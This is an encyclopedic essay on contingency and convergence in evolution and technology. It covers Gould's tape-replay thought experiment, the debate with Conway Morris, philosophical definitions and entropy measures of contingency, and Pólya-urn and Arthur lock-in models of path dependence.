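# Replaying the tape of history: contingency and convergence in evolution and technology

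## What it means to replay the tape of history

Replaying the tape of history is a thought experiment about whether events had to turn out roughly as they did. You imagine going back to an earlier moment, letting events run forward again, and comparing the new outcome with the old one. Biologists apply it to the evolution of life on Earth. Historians and economists ask the same kind of question about wars, inventions and technical standards. An outcome is robust if it would still have happened after small changes to earlier events, and fragile if it wouldn't. People who think much of history is fragile usually call it contingent. Those who think it is robust tend to point to convergence, in which separate lineages, inventors or societies independently reach similar results.

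The image of the tape comes from the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) imagined rewinding life to the time of the Burgess Shale, erasing everything that came later, and letting it run again. The Burgess Shale is a deposit in the Canadian Rockies, roughly half a billion years old, that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from soon after the first great burst of animal diversification. If every replay looks much like the real history, then that history was more or less inevitable. If the replays differ wildly from it, yet each makes sense on its own terms, then nobody at the start could have predicted mammals or self-aware minds. Gould expected wild differences and doubted that a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again.

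His reason was the die-off that he thought had followed the Burgess period. Suppose that a hundred basic body designs exist at the start and only ten survive to found all later animal life. If those ten win because they are better built, the same ten win every time. If luck picks them, then the number of possible sets of survivors is

$$\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13},$$

or about 17 trillion, and each replay will almost certainly draw a different set. Gould favoured luck, while granting that some groups may have had an edge that nobody now knows how to identify. The 17 trillion is a count of what luck *could* produce. It is no evidence that luck was at work, and it leaves open how many of those worlds would differ from ours in ways that anyone would care about.

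Gould used "contingent" to mean dependent on what came before, not random. Every step in a history has its causes, and a historian can explain the result afterwards: E happened because D came before it, and D because of C, B and A. If B had been different, some other result would have followed, and it would have been just as easy to explain. Gould thought that human history works the same way. If the American Civil War were run again from some earlier point, with a few well-chosen small changes, the South might have won, and past a certain stage its victory would have looked as inevitable as its defeat does now.

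### An ally who became the opponent

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had redescribed many of the Burgess animals, had the idea before Gould. In a 1985 monograph on *Wiwaxia*, a small Burgess animal covered in scales and spines, he wrote that "if the clock was turned back" and early animals diversified again, the successful body plans might have included *Wiwaxia*'s kin in place of the molluscs. Gould quotes this passage, and he also built on the idea that some of the Burgess animals were failed evolutionary experiments. Richard Fortey, a palaeontologist who reviewed Conway Morris's later book for the London Review of Books, remembered Conway Morris as the pioneer of that idea.

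By the time of his later book, *The Crucible of Creation*, Conway Morris (1998) had changed his view considerably. He calls rerunning the tape a rather trivial exercise. He concedes what looks like Gould's main point, that nobody in the Cambrian could have predicted humans, and adds that their arrival was probably not inevitable even four million years ago. But he says the same is true of any individual person. If his parents had made love on a different day in February 1950, he would not exist, and somebody else would have studied the Burgess fossils. If Charles Walcott had not found them in 1909, another geologist would have done so sooner or later.

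He thinks species are replaceable in much the same way. Natural selection is constant, and physics and chemistry rule out most conceivable designs, so evolution repeatedly arrives at the few that work. Beetles, squid, fish, turtles and whales between them use only a handful of basic swimming methods. Zachary Blount, a biologist who studies evolution in bacteria, quotes a short version of the thesis in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017): "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

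The comparison with Walcott assumes that a niche for an intelligent, tool-using animal existed before any lineage filled it, just as the fossils were in the hillside before anyone found them. This is much less obvious for the niche than for the fossils. Conway Morris has to show that such niches exist in advance, and he relies on the record of convergence to do so.

### Two experiments under one name

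Gould described his experiment in two ways and seems not to have noticed the difference. In his preface, the tape plays again "from an identical starting point". Later in the book, he tells the reader to alter some early event slightly and predicts that evolution will take a different course. A replay from identical conditions is a strict replay, and a replay with a change is an altered replay. The change, whether real or imagined, is called a perturbation.

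The philosopher John Beatty thinks the choice between an altered and a strict replay matters a lot. His 2017 blog essay *Replaying Life's Tape* uses the example of *Pikaia*, a small Burgess animal that Gould took to be the first known chordate, the group that includes all backboned animals. In an altered replay, you remove *Pikaia* and watch what follows. That would show how much later history depended on *Pikaia*, but not whether *Pikaia* had been lucky to survive, because the experimenter decided its fate. To find that out, you need a strict replay, in which you start before the die-off with every animal in place, run it many times, and count the runs in which *Pikaia* survives.

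The two experiments can give opposite results for the same process. A coin tossed repeatedly from what looks like the same position will land differently from toss to toss, but the result doesn't depend on how earlier tosses fell. A combination lock is the opposite, because the same digits always have the same effect and one wrong digit keeps the door shut.

Beatty believes that Gould meant the strict version, and he has a good passage to cite, in which Gould describes his "key experiment" as a fresh die-off among the same Burgess animals. For the argument about lucky survivors that reading must be right. It fits the Civil War example badly, though, since there Gould changes events on purpose. The likeliest explanation is that he held both beliefs, that chance picked the survivors and that small early differences grow into large later ones, and let one image carry the two of them. (Beatty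 had already separated two senses of contingency in Gould's work, unpredictability and dependence on the past, in a journal article of 2006 also called *Replaying Life's Tape*.)

### Why determinism does not settle it

A determinist holds that the laws of nature, together with the state of the world at one moment, fix everything that happens afterwards. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers points out that for such a person the strict replay is trivial. If the start is identical then so is the finish, and the chance of humans reappearing is not vanishingly small but exactly 1. Wagenmakers, in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, offers three ways to rescue the experiment:

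- Deny determinism and appeal to quantum mechanics. He is unsure how much quantum effects could matter to events as large as an asteroid strike.
- Change the starting point by an amount too small for a human observer to detect.
- Ask how plausible human intelligence would have seemed to an observer of roughly human ability who was watching from the start.

Undetectable changes look like the most useful of these, and they may be all that a strict replay needs. The 2006 article describes Gould's experiment as placing indistinguishable ancestors in indistinguishable environments, which is a weaker condition than making them identical. Two Cambrian seas could match in everything a biologist might measure and still differ in the positions of a few molecules. In a deterministic world, a "strict" replay of this kind is an altered one whose changes nobody can detect.

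A determinist could reply, as Wagenmakers also notes, that the asteroid did strike, so "if the asteroid had missed" describes something impossible and no conclusion drawn from it is worth anything. But this reasoning would also rule out ordinary claims about causes. As Beatty observes, saying that the asteroid killed the dinosaurs already implies something about how they would have fared without it. Beatty does think that determinists face a difficulty here. Their alternative past has to match the real one up to the moment of the change, and then something must happen that the laws of nature forbid, which philosophers call a minor miracle.

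Suppose, then, that small changes are allowed. Whether the world is deterministic now says very little about whether its outcomes are robust. A marble let go anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and that process is deterministic and robust. For a deterministic process that is fragile, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, throw away the whole-number part, and repeat:

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n \bmod 1.$$

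This rule involves no chance, but each step doubles a small gap between two values. A starting gap of one part in a billion therefore grows to the size of the whole interval in about thirty steps, since $2^{30}$ is a little over a billion. Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's general point: the present determines the future, but the approximate present does not approximately determine it.

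Chance processes also come in both kinds. If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the exact sequence will almost certainly never come up again, but the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Evolution can behave the same way. Blount's article describes twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that began as copies of one another and evolved separately in identical flasks. Mutations arose at random and in a different order in each population, yet after 60,000 generations all twelve had reached remarkably similar levels of fitness. The dispute between Gould and Conway Morris therefore depends on whether differences between runs shrink or grow over time. Showing that mutation is random would not prove Gould right, and proving determinism would not support Conway Morris.

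### How finely to describe an outcome

The coin tosses also show that a single process can be robust under one description and fragile under another, since the share of heads hardly varies between runs but the order of heads and tails varies completely. An outcome's grain of description is how finely someone specifies it, and much of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris depends on this grain.

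Conway Morris gives the clearest example of how an outcome's likelihood depends on how finely it is described. Seen from the Cambrian, he says, whales were no likelier than hundreds of other possible results, but some fast ocean-going animal that strains its food out of sea water was very likely, and perhaps almost inevitable. The same outcome can therefore, without contradiction, look fragile when described as whales with this ancestry and skeleton and robust when described as a large swimming filter-feeder. He accuses Gould of confusing the fate of one lineage with the chance that some lineage would evolve a given way of life.

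Gould accepted that some broad features of life are predictable, and he called the issue a question of scale. He thought the origin of life on Earth was virtually inevitable, given the chemistry of the early oceans and atmosphere. He expected animals that move about to have matching left and right sides, and large animals to have different shapes from small ones, because volume grows faster than surface area. Below some level of generality, contingency takes over. Gould set that level so high that almost every interesting event in life's history is contingent, while Conway Morris sets it much lower.

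This makes some of their disagreement look like a difference of interest. Gould wanted to know why there are mammals and why one small African lineage of primates survived, while Conway Morris wants to know which ways of living will evolve sooner or later. They could both be right about those questions, but they still disagree about the cases in between, including intelligence. Gould wavered on intelligence. In his preface he gives "anything like human intelligence" a vanishingly small chance of returning, but near the end of his fourth chapter he says he does not know whether self-conscious intelligence "in any form" falls above or below his boundary. Perhaps he meant something narrow by the first phrase and something broad by the second, in which case his famous claim is much more modest than it sounds.

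Both sides can also cheat by choosing how precisely to describe an outcome. Those arguing for convergence can describe it so loosely that every replay would contain it, while those arguing for contingency can add detail until none would. A claim that an outcome is robust therefore means little until whoever makes it has said how close a match would count, preferably before looking at the evidence.

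### Only one tape

Nobody can run any of these experiments on the real past. Gould acknowledged this when he proposed his, saying that one could specify the deciding experiment but not perform it. The single run that did take place is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because one result cannot show how much results vary. It is weaker still as evidence about intelligence, because only a run that produced intelligent beings could contain anyone to ask how likely they were. Humans would find themselves here whether intelligence arises in nearly every replay or in one out of a trillion.

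Everyone in the dispute therefore works with substitutes for the real experiment, and each lacks some part of it. Gould used one from the period after the dinosaurs died out, when giant flightless birds competed with mammals to be the large predators. In North America and Europe, the mammals won. In South America, which was then an island with its own giant birds and mammals, the birds did at least as well as the mammals. Gould counted this as a legitimate second run, but it is closer to an altered replay than to a strict one, because the South American birds were not close relatives of the northern ones and the mammals they faced were marsupials.

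Blount sees a similar trade-off between field and laboratory. On islands with similar habitats, evolution has played out repeatedly in its full natural complexity, but there is no complete record of what happened, and nobody can go back and change it. Flasks of bacteria allow identical starts, frozen ancestors and true reruns, but they begin with only one species, and the environment never changes. Mathematical models can be rerun any number of times, but the world they describe is invented. In human history, inventors have reached the same device separately, but it is hard to establish how independent they were, since people read the same books and inherit the same tools. A historian who asks what would have happened if Roosevelt had died in 1933 has the right world and the right starting point, but has to construct the second run by argument.

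## Two senses of contingency and how to measure them

In a 2006 article, Beatty distinguished two senses of contingency, which match the two kinds of replay. History is contingent in the unpredictability sense if the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and in the causal-dependence sense if different starting points lead to different outcomes, so that the outcome reflects its past. Much of the later philosophy of evolutionary contingency starts from this distinction, often by criticizing it.

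### Beatty's two senses

Beatty illustrates unpredictability with a computer simulation of populations of 100 individuals. A gene starts at the same frequency in every run and gives its carriers no advantage. Its frequency changes by chance from one generation to the next, which biologists call genetic drift, and within a hundred generations two runs have reached different frequencies. Gould emphasized mutation more. Two identical populations in identical environments will still get their mutations in a different order, and a mutation that helps in one genetic background may be useless in another. Gould therefore denied that natural selection in a given environment guarantees a particular outcome.

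For causal dependence, Beatty begins with something that lacks it. Nothing about the position of a marble at the bottom of a bowl reveals where inside the lip it began. Gould thought evolution was unlike this because of what he called historical constraints, features of an ancestor that limit the variations from which selection can choose. Beatty's example is whales and fish. Neither has legs, and it is clear enough why a swimming animal does better without them. But the ancestors of whales had four legs and the ancestors of fish had none, so selection had different material to work with, and whales still carry rudimentary pelvises. (This supports Gould only if the pelvis counts as part of the outcome. Anyone content with "a legless swimmer" will think that whales and fish behave much like the marble.)

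Both senses of contingency conflict with the view that selection drives every population in a given environment to one predictable result, whatever its ancestry. They differ in that random mutation makes the future partly independent of the past, while historical constraints make it depend on the past. Beatty points out in a footnote that chance can also lead to constraint. If two lineages acquire different mutations early on, they may eventually differ so much that selection has different variations to act on in each.

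The two senses are easy to confuse. Beatty points out that the best-known study of Caribbean *Anolis* lizards concludes from the influence of unique past events that repeats would turn out differently, which does not follow if the repeats begin from identical conditions. He also combines the two senses, defining a sequence of events as contingent if the earlier states were necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but insufficient to bring it about. *Pikaia* would qualify on Gould's account, because humans would not have evolved without it, but its survival did not guarantee that they would.

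### Dependent but inevitable

In *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* (2020), the philosopher Wong objects to causal dependence mainly because an outcome can depend on its past and still have been inevitable. In his example, every train from London St Pancras to Paris runs through Lille, so reaching Paris depends on passing through Lille. The platforms are side by side, and a few steps in the wrong direction would put a passenger on a train to Amsterdam. The destination is therefore very sensitive to where the passenger walks, but the signs are clear and the trains are reliable, so nearly everyone who sets out for Paris gets there.

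Wong makes the same point with a marble and a bowl that has two wells. The marble ends up in the well on the side where it is released. If a right-handed person releases it on the right nearly every time, it will almost certainly end up in the right well, even though the result depends entirely on where it starts. Wong therefore distinguishes how probable each route to an outcome is, which he calls trajectory propensity, from whether the outcome would still come about by some other route if conditions changed, which he calls counterfactual robustness. He thinks Conway Morris argues only for the robustness of humans, given that life has begun, and leaves open how probable it was that life would begin.

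The objection also applies to an older account. *Historical contingency* (1997), by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, treats an event as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. An event is highly contingent if a slightly different start would have prevented it, and close to necessary if only a very different start would have. Unlike Beatty's causal dependence, this makes contingency a matter of degree. It also keeps necessity separate from causation, because an event with a full set of causes may still be highly contingent if few other sets of causes would have produced it. But her measure leaves out how likely the other starts were. Wong describes a trait that requires one genome and would fail to evolve from another that differs by a single letter of DNA. The trait is extremely sensitive to its starting point, but that hardly matters if the cell's error-correction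 almost never lets the second genome spread.

Wong reports that Eric Desjardins, another philosopher of biology, calls an outcome path dependent only if more than one outcome is possible and the probabilities of the outcomes change with the path taken. For example, a process might go through state 1 with probability 0.8 or state 2 with probability 0.2, and then reach either of two outcomes with equal probability, whichever state it went through. Neither outcome is inevitable, but the process is not path dependent because the route doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes. Economists often use a looser definition that requires only that earlier events change the probabilities of later ones. It would include a process whose branches all lead to the same final outcome, where earlier events affect only the intermediate steps.

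Beatty has changed his own view in a similar direction. By 2011, in a paper with Carrera that Wong cites, he thought that causal dependence alone failed to capture chance, and that the earlier event must itself have been unpredictable. His 2017 essay illustrates this with the film *Run Lola Run*, in which Lola takes the same phone call and sets off running three times, and small accidents on the way lead to three very different endings. Sensitivity to initial conditions explains why the small differences become large, but not where they came from. In the film, and in Gould's replay as Beatty reads it, they come from events that might well not have happened. The combined definition of 2006 required uncertainty about whether the necessary event would lead to the outcome. Beatty's later view adds uncertainty about whether the event itself would happen, so the lottery that *Pikaia* survived is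 part of what makes us contingent.

Wong's own proposal drops the shape of the causal chain and keeps only the probability. An outcome is contingent, within a stated range of possible histories, if its probability is neither 0 nor 1, and the lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. Suppose that a first event has probability 0.4, that it leads to a second with probability 0.3, and that the second leads to the outcome with probability 0.6. The outcome then has probability

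$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.072$$

by this route, and any other routes add their own share. This account handles both kinds of replay, but nearly every outcome in biology will count as contingent to some degree. Wong also grants that it does no better than Desjardins's account against the standards he sets, and he is content to keep both.

### Which processes count

The definitions so far describe only the structure of a history, so they would apply equally to mutations, asteroid strikes or train passengers. Gould had a more specific aim, which was to show that natural selection within populations cannot explain the large-scale pattern of life, including which groups died out and which diversified.

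McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* (2017), argue that contingency in general does not support Gould's claim, because natural selection is itself a source of contingency. Suppose that three-colour vision spread among our primate ancestors because it helped them find ripe fruit. It could spread only if parents passed it on, and it had to arise after those ancestors began eating fruit. The outcome therefore depended on initial conditions and the order of events, even though every step was ordinary natural selection. Gould therefore needs contingency that comes from particular processes that selection within populations cannot account for.

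Derek Turner, in an article of 2011, had already picked out one such process. As McConwell and Currie present him, Turner reads Gould as speaking of random sorting among whole species, in which some lineages survive and others die out for reasons unrelated to how well they suit their surroundings. This fits Gould's lottery among the Burgess animals better than anything about mutation does. Turner adds that the sorting must be free of constraint, and it is easy to see why. If extinction removed lineages at random until none remained, nobody could predict the order, but the end would be certain. Beatty, by contrast, counts mutation as a source of contingency and leaves out drift, mainly because he thinks Gould did. McConwell and Currie suggest that Beatty and Turner may be talking about different scales, in which case they don't disagree. If they both mean the large-scale pattern, then which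 process matters most is an empirical question, and no definition will settle it. (Turner told them that he is happy to include sources at both scales.)

McConwell and Currie return to colour vision to show that the meaning of an outcome depends on its source. The quokka, a small Australian marsupial, also has three-colour vision, but it eats grass, shrubs and leaves, and nothing suggests that its ancestors ate fruit. They conclude that mammals share developmental machinery that makes a third pigment easy to evolve, and that this inheritance explains the similarity better than a common environment does. Cuttlefish have eyes much like ours and are masters of camouflage, yet they seem to be colour-blind, presumably because they lack that machinery. On this reading, a case of convergence supports Gould. The argument is suggestive, but McConwell and Currie assume that colour vision would benefit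 a cuttlefish. They also rely on a loose sense of "the same machinery", since they acknowledge that at least one marsupial may have made its third pigment from a different gene. They accept that a single trait cannot settle the matter.

If sources matter, it would help to know how strong each one is. Wong's *Sources of evolutionary contingency* grades them by Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

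$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If a gene could mutate in four equally likely ways, the entropy would be 2 bits. If one of those mutations happened 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits, although each mutation would still happen by chance. This is why "random" mutation can be a weak source of contingency. Wong's thesis, *A Study of Evolutionary Contingency*, concludes that the chemistry of mutation often biases it towards particular results, and that mass extinctions and some forms of drift are much better examples of strong sources.

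### Splitting the uncertainty

In a footnote to his paper on probability, Wong suggests that entropy could also measure how path dependent an outcome is, with more entropy meaning more contingency. This seems to reverse Desjardins's ranking. Even odds give the highest entropy, but Desjardins calls a process with nearly even odds only weakly path dependent. The trouble is that entropy alone does not distinguish uncertainty that remains once the start is known from uncertainty about which start it was. These correspond to Beatty's two senses, and a standard identity separates them:

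$$H(O) = H(O \mid S) + I(O;S).$$

Here $S$ is the starting point and $O$ is the outcome. $H(O)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. $H(O \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after we know the start, so it measures unpredictability. The mutual information, $I(O;S)$, is how much knowing the start reduces the uncertainty, so it measures dependence on the past.

In this example, which is mine and not from Beatty or Wong, there are two equally likely starts, A and B, and two possible outcomes, X and Y.

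| From start A | From start B | Unpredictability (bits) | Dependence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 50%, Y 50% | X 50%, Y 50% | 1 | 0 |
| X always | Y always | 0 | 1 |
| X 90%, Y 10% | X 10%, Y 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| X always | X always | 0 | 0 |

When both starts give even odds, the outcome depends only on chance and provides no information about the start. Chance plays no role when each start always leads to its own outcome, so the start can be identified from the outcome. The marble in the ordinary bowl is the case in which X always happens. Both measures are zero in that case, which matches the picture of evolution that Gould rejected on both counts.

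The 90/10 case shows how the two senses share out a single bit. Each start leaves odds of 90 to 10, and the entropy of those odds is

$$-(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47.$$

Overall, X and Y are equally likely, so the total is 1 bit and the remaining 0.53 is dependence. This example mixes the two senses but does not quite meet Beatty's combined definition, because X can happen from either start, so neither start is strictly necessary. The definition is met if A leads to X half the time and B never does, because A is then necessary for X but not sufficient. In that case, the total is about 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 is unpredictability and 0.31 is dependence.

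Neither number measures everything that people mean by contingency. Suppose that intelligence evolves in one replay out of a million. We can then predict almost perfectly that it won't evolve in a given replay, and the entropy is only about 0.00002 bits. Yet to anyone living in the one world where it did, its evolution would be a very strong example of contingency in Gould's sense. His claim about humans concerns the probability of one particular outcome, so Wong's own account in terms of probability suits it better. Entropy also ignores how much the outcomes differ. An equal chance of two nearly identical beetles has the same entropy as an equal chance of a whale or a squid.

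Estimating the probabilities is also a practical problem. Wong thinks studies of mutation and repeated evolution often contain enough data to do it. But if one outcome had a 75% chance and another had 25%, ten replays from the same start would all give the more likely outcome about one time in eighteen. The entropy calculated from those ten results would be 0 bits, while the true entropy would be 0.81 bits.

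### Grain and range

We can't say how contingent a process is until we have fixed how finely to describe events and which starting conditions to allow. Without those choices, the two measures of contingency can take almost any values for the same process.

Suppose a large filter-feeder evolves in every replay, an example borrowed from Conway Morris. Either a mammal lineage or a fish lineage enters the niche, with equal chance. The mammal lineage produces one of two whale-like species with equal chance, and the fish lineage produces one of two shark-like species with equal chance. If we describe the outcome as "a large filter-feeder", it scores 0 for both unpredictability and dependence. If we describe it as a mammal or a fish, it scores 0 for unpredictability and 1 for dependence. If we describe it by species, it scores 1 for both. The scores differ even though the process is the same, and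 dividing the outcomes more finely can never lower either one.

The description of the start matters in a different way, because it determines which sense of contingency the uncertainty counts toward. In the case where both starts give even odds, each start might have two versions, one that always leads to X and one that always leads to Y. An observer who can't tell the versions apart finds 1 bit of unpredictability and no dependence, while one who can finds 1 bit of dependence and no unpredictability. In a deterministic world, a complete description of the start would turn all unpredictability into dependence, so Beatty's distinction applies there only to starts described less completely, as his "indistinguishable" ancestors are.

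The description of an outcome also includes when it is observed. The thesis chapter *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* points out that histories which have diverged may later converge. On its account, we were bound to end up here if most of the possible paths lead to this point. An observer who compares the paths while they are still apart will therefore find more dependence than one who waits.

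Dependence also varies with how likely each starting point is. In the bowl with two wells, dependence is 1 bit if the marble is equally likely to start on either side. It falls to about 0.08 bits if the marble starts on the right 99 times in 100, and to 0 if it can only start there, even though the bowl is the same. Equal weights are useful for describing the bowl, and realistic weights for predicting where the marble will end up. Two sides could keep disagreeing about whether its resting place is "really" contingent if one had the bowl in mind and the other the right-handed person.

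In *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, Wong (2019) thinks this happens in the real debate. He calls the set of histories being considered the modal range, and argues that a claim about contingency is incomplete unless it specifies one. For instance, the biologist Geerat Vermeij accepts contingency for early periods such as the Cambrian but denies it for later ones, when inherited body plans restrict what can still evolve. Gould's view has a similar structure, though many of his critics have missed it. He accepted that crustaceans evolved feeding appendages repeatedly because they already had the developmental precursors. The appendages are therefore robust if every replay begins after those precursors are in place. But Gould also thought that such constraints could easily have been different, so the appendages are fragile if the replays begin earlier.

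## Mathematical models of path dependence

Economists usually explain path dependence with two kinds of model, one about coloured balls in an urn and the other about customers choosing between rival technologies. In the simplest cases, a few lines of algebra give the probability of every outcome.

### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another ball of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, traces this scheme to the mathematician George Pólya, who wanted to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

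Suppose that you draw four times. The chance of three reds followed by a black is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{20},$$

and the chance of a black followed by three reds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{5} = \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The denominators match because the urn gains one ball per draw, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. By the same reasoning, any particular sequence with $k$ reds in $n$ draws has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so

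$$P(k \text{ reds in } n \text{ draws}) = \frac{n!}{k!(n-k)!} \times \frac{k!(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After 999 draws, every count of added reds from 0 to 999 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. By contrast, nearly all long runs of fair coin tosses come out close to half heads.

Each run of the urn still settles down. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another ball moves the red share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nor does anything pull the share in a particular direction. If $R$ of the $N$ balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

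$$\frac{R}{N}\cdot\frac{R+1}{N+1} + \frac{N-R}{N}\cdot\frac{R}{N+1} = \frac{R}{N},$$

which is the share it had already. So the red share converges in every run, but to a different value each time, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

Early draws matter far more than late ones. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. Once the urn has reached 51 balls of each colour, one more red raises red's expected final share by only half a percentage point. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, luck makes little difference because there are already so many balls, and red's final share lands between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs.

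Pemantle's proof that the share converges implies a limit on what we can learn from a history that happened only once. The draws have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a biased coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand and then left fixed. An observer who sees red settle at 80% therefore can't tell, however long they watch, whether a few lucky draws made red popular or whether red had an 80% chance on every draw from the start. Adding some black balls by hand would distinguish the two, because it would change the later draws from the urn but not the later tosses of the coin.

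The Pólya urn is not path dependent, though, if path dependence strictly requires that the order of earlier events matter, because its future depends only on how many reds and blacks have come up. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Page (2005) calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and objects to people using the urn as the standard example of path dependence. The looser definition common among economists does include the urn. Page also warns against confusing the urn with sensitivity to initial conditions, in which a tiny difference at the start grows without chance. Two runs of the urn start with the same two balls and diverge by chance.

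Page also distinguishes processes in which the past affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long run. In what he calls the balancing process, you return the ball you drew along with one of the opposite colour. Every draw changes the odds of the next one, but the share of each colour always converges to one half.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose that for each ball drawn you add 1,000 of the same colour and one of the other. The share of each colour again converges to one half in every run, which Pemantle notes many people find counterintuitive. But the growth rate he gives implies that the number of draws must increase by a factor of roughly $10^{150}$ to halve an imbalance. A market that worked this way would eventually split evenly, but over any period a historian could study, its shares would stay close to where the first few customers had left them.

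### Nonlinear urns

In Pólya's urn, a colour with 70% of the balls has a 70% chance of coming up next. Customers may respond more or less strongly than this to popularity. A nonlinear urn allows for this by letting the chance of adding a red ball be any function $f(x)$ of the red share $x$. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, credits the idea to three separate groups: Hill, Lane and Sudderth; Blum and Brennan, in 1980; and the economist W. Brian Arthur with the mathematicians Ermoliev and Kaniovski, in 1983.

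If $n$ balls have gone in so far, the expected change in the share at the next step is

$$\frac{f(x)-x}{n+1}.$$

The share rises on average where $f(x)$ is above $x$ and falls where it is below, so it can settle only where $f(x) = x$. The slope of $f$ at such a point determines whether the share settles there. If the slope is less than 1, $f(x)$ is below $x$ just above the point and above $x$ just below it, so the share drifts back after any small disturbance. If the slope is more than 1, small disturbances grow, and the random draws always cause some, so the share does not settle there. Pólya's urn is the borderline case, with $f(x) = x$ and a slope of 1 everywhere, so its share can settle at any value.

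Now suppose that each new customer asks three earlier ones, chosen at random, what they bought, and copies the majority. At least two of the three will have bought red with probability

$$f(x) = 3x^2(1-x) + x^3 = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

Setting this equal to $x$ gives $x(2x-1)(x-1) = 0$, so the candidates are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope is $6x - 6x^2$, which is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and 1.5 at $x = 1/2$. An even split is therefore unstable, and one colour takes the whole market in every run. At a share of 60%, red gets 64.8% of new customers, and at 90% it gets 97.2%. Franchini presents this as the simplest version of Arthur's theory of how markets lock in. The result is similar with more than two options, and *Positive reinforced generalized time-dependent Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2022) proves that a single colour takes over in a broad class of urns with strong reinforcement.

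This depends on everybody copying. Suppose instead that a fraction $q$ of customers copy the majority of three and the rest toss a fair coin. The slope at one half is then $1.5q$. If fewer than two thirds of customers copy, the slope is below 1, an even split is stable, and every run ends there. If 80% copy, there are two stable shares, about 15% and 85%, and luck determines which one a run reaches. At $q = 0.5$, every gain in red's share makes the next customer more likely to choose red, but red still always finishes with half the market, so early luck has no lasting effect. Page argues more generally that increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, are not sufficient for path dependence. He thinks they aren't necessary either, because almost any constraint of space or money that makes one choice crowd out another can also produce path dependence.

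Experimenters can measure the curve $f$. In *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), participants guessed which of two urns they were facing after seeing how many earlier participants had guessed each way. Their responses followed an S-shaped curve, which can have two stable points, and there were signs of more than one stable state when the question was difficult. This fits the calculation above if people rely more on others when they have less information of their own.

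### Arthur's two technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models some of the reasons behind customers' choices, which urn models leave out. The model became famous through a later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The 1983 paper begins with an imaginary island where cars all arrive at about the same time and no driver cares which side of the road to use. By chance, more drivers use one side, others follow, and soon everybody drives on that side, though nobody could have predicted which side it would be.

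In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and each chooses once and for all. There are equal numbers of two types. R-types have a taste for A and S-types a taste for B, but both also care how many people have already adopted each technology, $n_A$ and $n_B$:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
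|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. Returns are increasing if $r$ and $s$ are positive. That could happen because a technology improves with use, as Arthur thought supersonic aircraft had done, or because users benefit from one another. The overview *Path Dependence* gives railways as an example of the second case, since a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its neighbours use it.

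At first everyone follows their own taste. But an S-type will give up B for A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s},$$

and from then on both types choose A, so its lead only grows. R-types defect to B in the same way if B gets far enough ahead. An outside observer knows all the payoffs but not the order in which people will arrive. To this observer, A's lead is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability until it hits one of two barriers. Past either barrier the market has locked in: later adopters choose the leader whatever their taste, because of the choices other people have already made.

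Put the barriers at leads of plus and minus 10. Let $p$ be the probability that A wins when its lead is $x$. The walk is fair, so the expected final lead must equal the present one:

$$10p - 10(1-p) = x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{x+10}{20}.$$

When neither technology leads, each has a 50% chance of locking in, and an early lead of 3 adopters raises the leader's chance to 65%. Lock-in occurs when the lead reaches 10, so its square must reach 100. The square grows by an average of 1 per adopter, so lock-in from an even start takes an average of 100 adopters.

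This model is path dependent in the strict sense, at least for arrivals, because the same twenty people with the same tastes can produce different outcomes if they arrive in a different order. If ten R-types come first and ten S-types follow, all twenty adopt A. If the S-types come first, all twenty adopt B. If the types alternate, each technology gets ten adopters.

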